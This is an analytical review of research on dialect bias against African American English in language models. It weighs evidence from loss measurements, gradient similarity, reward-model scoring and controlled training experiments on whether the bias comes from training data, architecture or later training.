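loss = −ln P(actual next token)

The loss is measured in *nats* because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If a model gives the next token a probability of 0.20, its loss on that token is 1.61 nats. At a probability of 0.114, the loss is 2.17 nats, or 0.56 more.

Yang measured loss on the AAE and SAE versions of the ReDial questions, using nine models that had only been through pretraining. Every model had a higher loss on AAE, by 0.47 to 0.66 nats, with an average gap of 0.56. At that average, the actual next token typically gets about 57% as much probability in AAE as in SAE. Larger models may not do much better. Lin and colleagues measured perplexities of 9.4 for SAE and 17.5 for AAE in Llama 3.1 70B. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so this is a gap of roughly 0.62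 nats.

A higher loss on AAE is not unfair in itself, because AAE makes up a tiny share of pretraining text and a model that predicts text well should give rare forms a lower probability. The loss matters to users if it leads to worse answers, and two experiments suggest that it explains only part of the accuracy gap. Lin and colleagues added typos to SAE questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE questions. The two larger models they tested still did worse on AAE, but the smallest did not.

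In Yang's version, nine models lost 3.09 percentage points on AAE, but no more than 1.23 on SAE questions with altered characters or translated into other languages. One alteration dropped 15% of characters, which raised perplexity more than AAE did. The small loss from this alteration is surprising, because deleting characters from a maths problem should sometimes delete a digit. This makes the comparison less convincing than Lin and colleagues'.

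In the last layer, the internal states for AAE questions were closer to those for the SAE originals than the states for the altered or translated questions were, yet accuracy fell most on AAE. Average similarity between internal states can evidently miss differences that affect the answer.

### Training updates from matched texts

When a model learns from a text, training adjusts each of its weights slightly up or down. The list of these adjustments follows from the *gradient*, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight. To compare the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two texts, Yang calculated their cosine similarity:

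similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so the two texts would change the model in nearly the same way. The similarity between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Real gradients have billions of numbers, and Yang compressed them to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving their similarities.

If a model learned the same thing from a question in either dialect, the two versions should have similar gradients. The table gives the average similarity to an SAE question across the nine models.

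| Compared with an SAE question | Similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE question | 0.57 |
| The same question, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same question, extra characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same question, 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same question in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same question, random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same question, every other letter a capital | 0.29 |

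An SAE question's gradient is less similar to that of its AAE version than to that of a different SAE question. Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

The other rows suggest a simpler explanation: these gradients depend mostly on what a text looks like, and two ordinary SAE questions look alike. Dropping characters has almost the same effect as AAE, and random capitals, which leave the meaning intact, have a slightly larger one. Gradient similarity also doesn't measure how hard a text is to predict or learn from. Putting every other letter in capitals made the text slightly easier to predict per token than the original, but it gave the least similar gradient.

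The table also lacks a comparison with unrelated questions in AAE, so it does not show whether the 0.35 similarity for matched questions reflects their shared meaning. If an SAE question and an unrelated AAE question had a similarity of only 0.10, the 0.35 would show that the model detects much of the shared content despite the change of dialect. If unrelated questions also scored 0.35, shared meaning would have made no difference.

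Yang took the gradient method from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to translations and typing errors. In that paper's weaker models, some altered versions of a text also had gradients no closer to the original's than those of unrelated texts. In more capable models, the gradient of the same text in French or in odd capitals was closer to the original's than that of an unrelated English text. The AAE result may also reverse in more capable models, since Yang's largest had only 12 billion parameters. Yang's models had also finished training, so their gradients show how one more text would change them, rather than what happened earlier in training.

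### Ten reward models

Yang tested ten reward models, which are used in preference training, by having them score the same correct answer after the SAE and AAE versions of a question. If only the content mattered, the two scores would be equal. Eight models gave different scores, with five scoring the answer higher after the SAE version and three after the AAE version. Which version scored higher also varied with the subject of the question.

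| Task | Average score difference, SAE minus AAE |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All the effects are small. The ten models score on very different scales, so those with the widest range of scores influence these averages most. Even so, the effect changes sign within every reward model, which is evidence against a general penalty for AAE questions.

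The test may not show much about training, because only the question's dialect varied. Preference training compares replies to the same question, so if a reward model scores every reply to an AAE question 0.43 points lower, the replies keep their order and the language model learns the same thing from them. Dialect affects this training when it changes which reply scores higher, as it sometimes did in the tests by Mire and colleagues.

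In a second test, the reward models scored single tokens, without context, as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the AAE texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". Yang takes this to mean that the penalties depend on context rather than on individual words. But many of the SAE tokens come from exam-style questions, and a word like "Calculate" would be a strange answer in any dialect, so the difference in scores may not be due to dialect.

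### Learned weights and training data

Yang concludes that the gap accumulates at every stage. The measurements do find some difference at each stage, but they are in tokens per word, nats, cosines and reward points, which can't be added together. If the gap accumulated, a larger gap at one stage would produce a larger gap at the next. The only direct test of this found evidence against it. When feeding in characters changed the gap in a model's certainty about a question, the gap in its certainty about the answer did not change with it (the correlation was 0.001 across 13,197 pairs of questions).

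The character test suggests that most of the accuracy gap lies in the model's learned weights, but those weights depend on the training data as well as the model's design. A model trained on very little AAE would have a high loss on it because of the data, even though the loss can be measured only in the model. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments therefore cannot identify when in training the gaps arise.

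Changing the training is a better way to find out, as Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) did in *DiaLLM*. They continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian and Jamaican English, and then trained them to follow ordinary instructions. In one test, they used a set of standard language tasks and a version of the same set converted to AAE by fixed rules. The table gives the scores before and after both training steps.

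| Model | SAE before | AAE before | SAE after | AAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between the dialects shrank in all three models, but only Qwen became clearly better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its SAE score fell, and Gemma got worse at both. Each model's gap had already narrowed after the first step, before any instruction training. It might have narrowed just as much after training on 20 million tokens of SAE, if further training of any kind mainly lowers scores on the standard tasks. Training a second copy of each model on that much SAE would separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of more training.

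## Whether the data or the model is the source

Yang gives evidence that most of the accuracy gap lies in the learned weights. This is consistent with blaming either the data or the model for dialect bias, because the weights are part of the model but come from its training text. People who disagree about the source often accept the same evidence but mean different things by "the model".

People who disagree about whether a bias comes from the data or the model may also be arguing about blame. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, separates the location of a bias from moral or legal responsibility for it. If a prejudice comes from web pages, the company that chose those pages and sold the model may still be responsible for the result.

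### Four meanings of "intrinsic"

People who call a bias *intrinsic to the model* may have any of four things in mind.

| Meaning of "the model" | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and tokenizer | The way the model splits and processes text produces the bias | Train different designs on the same text |
| Training objective | The quantity that training minimises produces or exaggerates the bias | Change the objective and keep the text and design |
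| Learned weights | The finished model contains the bias | Alter the model's internal states and see whether its answers change |
| Developers' choices in preference training | The preference data or the reward model adds the bias or leaves it in place | Change only the preference training |

Yang's claim that the bias is in the model's learned weights could be true wherever the bias came from, so it does not conflict with Deas and colleagues' finding that training corpora contain very little African American English.

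The term "pretraining" is similarly ambiguous. Barnhart and colleagues trace covert bias to pretraining, which rules out preference training as its origin, at least in Llama 3. But pretraining combines text, an architecture, a tokenizer and an objective, and the bias could depend on any of them. Filters make the source even harder to classify, because a block list that removes AAE changes the data but is itself a developer's choice.

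Once the meanings are clear, two factual questions remain. Would the bias disappear if developers trained the same design on different text, or a different design on the same text? The answer to both could be yes.

### Prejudice in the text

One argument for the data as the source is that people held these biases long before large language models existed. American landlords turned away callers who spoke AAE, and Germans associated dialects with a lack of education. People express such views in novels, jokes and forum posts, and a model has to learn which words go together to predict that text well. A network with random weights has no associations with Bavarian or AAE, so it can learn such specific stereotypes only from its training data.

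Results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa are consistent with the data being the source. GPT-2 predicts the next token and RoBERTa fills in blanks, and their architectures also differ, but part of RoBERTa's training text, OpenWebText, was built to imitate GPT-2's. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, both models associated the same five adjectives most strongly with African American English (AAE).

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared models' stereotypes directly with their training text. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they measured how strongly the corpus links the group to each word, using *pointwise mutual information*:

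PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If "Italy" appears in 1% of passages and "lazy" in 2%, both would appear in 0.02% of passages by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.04%, the PMI is log 2, or 0.69.

The more strongly the corpus favoured the stereotyped word, the more strongly OLMo 2 and Pythia models with a billion parameters tended to favour it. This correlation was absent before training, significant on both stereotype benchmarks from step 2,000, and fairly stable after its early rise. In OLMo 2, the stereotype scores rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. The analysis adjusted for word frequency and sentence length, but a correlation cannot prove that the word pairs in the corpus caused the preference.

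Covert bias is harder to explain by the training data, because few writers state that people who say "she be drinking" are lazy. A model might link the grammar to Black speakers and then apply a stereotype about them, or it might learn from mocking imitations of African American English, but nobody has shown which. Searching the training text for explicit statements of the stereotype would miss both.

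### Hooker's argument about design

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that the data cannot fully explain a model's bias. To fix the data, Hooker writes, developers would have to know in advance which features cause harm and label them throughout the dataset, which is rarely feasible with text from the web. Even then, a model could use other features as proxies. For example, if developers deleted every mention of race, "finna" would still suggest a Black speaker.

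Some bias will therefore stay in the data, and how much harm it does depends on the model's design. Hooker compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere. Developers usually aim for high average accuracy, which favours common kinds of text over rare ones. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, or stopping training early, can reduce accuracy mainly on rare kinds of text.

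One of Hooker's examples is *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits what a model can reveal about any single person's data. It caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. If the cap is 1, an SAE tweet with a gradient of size 0.8 keeps its full influence, but an AAE tweet with a gradient of size 4, perhaps because the model predicts it badly, loses three quarters of its influence. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that such training reduces accuracy much more for underrepresented groups, which according to Hooker include people who tweet in AAE.

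This argument holds even if the bias does not originate in the design, as long as some designs do less harm than others with the same imperfect text. Developers would then share responsibility for the problem. But the evidence is about error rates on rare groups, so it supports the view that design affects how well a model understands AAE. It is much weaker evidence on whether design affects a model's association of AAE with laziness.

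Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) later studied tokenizers in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained models with 1.27 billion parameters on the same corpus of 31 languages, using 54 different tokenizers. For every language, the choice of tokenizer affected prediction quality more than the random seed did. It mattered most for languages with little training text (the correlation between a language's share of the text and its spread in prediction quality across tokenizers was −0.52). Giving those languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer made the models predict them worse. Hooker's claim that harm depends on data and design together therefore holds for prediction quality, but Meister and colleagues did not measure judgements of speakers either.

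### How 60% becomes 100%

*Bias amplification* means that a model's answers show a stronger bias than its training text. Suppose 60% of the sentences about speakers of some dialect describe them as lazy, and the rest describe them as hard-working. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6. It will answer "lazy" about 60 times in 100 if it samples from its probabilities, but all 100 times if it always picks the likelier answer. The table adds a second text, in which 40% of the sentences describe the speakers as lazy.

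| Sentences that say "lazy" | "Lazy" answers when drawn at random | "Lazy" answers when always picking the likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 100 |

Changing the text adds 20 "lazy" answers with random drawing and 100 with the other rule. Changing the rule adds 40 "lazy" answers with one text and removes 40 with the other. The text determines the direction of the bias and the rule determines its size, so the bias can't be divided into a percentage from each. The rule is not part of the model's weights, and users can often change it.

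*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites studies in which models had stronger biases than their training data, and concludes that cleaner data alone will probably not remove them. That may be right for some biases. The paper's best example is that models prefer model-written text to human-written text, a preference they are unlikely to have learned from their data. Dialect prejudice is different because people had it before models did, so models could have learned it from human writing.

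The training objective is a less likely amplifier than it may seem. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a model may push an association from 70% in the data to nearly 90% in order to reduce its training loss. But for the usual loss, that would be a mistake. If 70% of programmers in the text are men and the model gives "man" a probability of q, the average loss is

−0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

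If an outcome occurs 70% of the time in the text, a model that assigns it probability q has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 0.76 when q is 0.9, so the model does best by matching the text. The objective alone does not reward exaggeration, though a model can still become overconfident, for instance through repeated training on a small dataset.

A model's associations can also differ from those in its corpus because it learned them from earlier training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that 65.6% of the model's associations contradicted those in its clinical corpus, and concluded that the model had generated most of its bias itself. But ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on other text, which could have supplied those associations. Associations that contradict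 the corpus are also not amplified versions of those it contains.

### Differences that come from the test

A third position is that the test, rather than the data or the model, creates some of the differences. For example, reward models strongly preferred SAE when a program had written the AAE, but showed no consistent preference when people had written it. Before looking for the cause of a difference, researchers should check that it exceeds random variation and that the test measures what they think it does.

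Random variation can be large. Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in ten copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in their random training seed. The overall score on one benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Someone who compared two of these copies without knowing about the seeds might have looked for the cause in the training data.

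A test can also hide bias. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models' stereotype scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.552 in English and from 0.510 to 0.521 in other languages. The lower scores may reflect poor comprehension rather than less bias, because a model that barely understands a language chooses between two sentences almost at random, which gives a score near 0.5. The study therefore compares each model's gap with a noise floor and injects an artificial shift to check what the test can detect.

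This position cannot easily explain Hofmann and colleagues' results with short, closely matched pairs, or the German results when the prompt only named a dialect. It explains individual results, especially small ones, better than the overall pattern.

### Base models with the same later training

Researchers can separate the effects of preference training from those of earlier training by giving different base models the same preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) does this with reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model.

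Ten published reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about *agency*, or individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones did so for words about *communion*, or relationships, such as "friends". The effects were small to medium, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any instruction or preference training.

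The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and stabilised about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. Other researchers' reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour.

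An inherited preference can amplify itself. In theory, preference training changes the probability of an answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a base model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6 and "hard-working" 0.4. In an extreme case, a reward model built from it might use the logarithms of those probabilities as its rewards. With β set to 1, training squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "lazy" rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. This can happen even if the preference data never mentions the dialect. Christian and colleagues did not test dialect, so it is unknown whether real reward models pass on a prejudice in this way.

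Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design for instruction training. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. They compared two ways of grouping the 12 resulting models and their original versions using a *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other.

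| Models grouped by | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But even 0.104 is low, so models with the same base still differed a good deal.

Both studies provide good evidence that preference or instruction training is not the main source of the differences they measured. Neither shows that the data is the source, because Llama and Gemma differ from each other in architecture and tokenizer as well as training text, and so do OLMo and T5.

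### One design with different text

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained a small encoder from scratch on different versions of a corpus of about 100 million words, changing only the text between runs. Each run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They measured bias as the average score on two benchmarks of stereotyped sentences.

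One version of the corpus contained a gender-swapped copy after each sentence with a gendered word. This made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced the bias. To check that the extra text was not responsible, another version contained duplicates of the same number of random sentences instead. This reduced the bias only slightly. The result held across several random seeds.

Trhlik and colleagues also removed the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, while removing the same number of other sentences did not have the same effect. But when a Llama model rewrote the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that Llama may have added its own biases. Another possibility is that the rewriting removed the insults but kept the stereotypes, since it was meant to preserve the meaning.

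These controls make the experiment strong evidence that the content of the training text causes stereotypes, at least in a small model. However, removing toxic text might not help AAE speakers. One of the toxicity classifiers came from the developer of toxic-bert, which scores AAE as more toxic than SAE. The filter may therefore have removed harmless AAE along with the insults. The benchmarks would not have detected any increase in the model's prejudice against the dialect.

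Yahia and colleagues compared larger, billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The models all showed broadly similar stereotypes. Five models used two corpora, Dolma and DCLM, in different proportions, and their scores on one benchmark ranged from 61.0% to 63.5%, where 50% would mean no preference for stereotypes. The score did not rise or fall steadily as the share of DCLM increased. One quality filter raised the score on another benchmark by 3.7 points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points with another.

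Such small effects may be chance. The team analysed only one run per mixture, and the smaller Pythia models' scores on that second benchmark had varied by 3.9 points when only the seed changed. The results also do not show that data is unimportant, because the mixtures are largely English web text, and if they all contain the same stereotypes, models trained on them should have similar scores. Trhlik and colleagues got clearer effects because they changed the specific sentences they suspected.

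### Different designs with one text

To test the effect of architecture, researchers have to keep the training text constant. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral architectures on each of three corpora, one medical and two from the general web. All nine models had fewer than 180 million parameters and learned from 89 billion tokens. The team then measured whether mentioning a patient's ethnicity raised or lowered the probability the models gave to a painkiller prescription.

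The results depended on the training corpus. For Black patients, the models trained on medical text tended to prescribe more painkillers than when the prompt gave no ethnicity, while those trained on web text tended to prescribe fewer. The architecture also seemed to matter. Of the three models trained on FineWeb, one of the web corpora, only Llama prescribed more opioids for every ethnic group except Asian patients.

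The effect of architecture is less certain than the effect of the data, because Maslenkova and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of architecture and corpus. The Llama result might not recur with another random seed. The models also differed slightly in size, and the team leaves the cause of the differences in results open. Each corpus also had its own tokenizer, so comparing corpora does not isolate the effect of the text.

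None of these experiments tested how models judge dialect speakers. Painter and colleagues trained models on more dialect text, but they measured task performance. Yang names controlled training experiments as the next step. Trhlik and colleagues' method would take little enough compute for a first attempt. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on an ordinary corpus, a second on the same corpus without hostile remarks about AAE and its speakers, and a third on the corpus with more everyday text by AAE speakers. They would need control copies trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed or added, several random seeds, and a second architecture trained on the same corpora. Matched guise probing would then show which changes made "lazy" less probable after "she be drinking".
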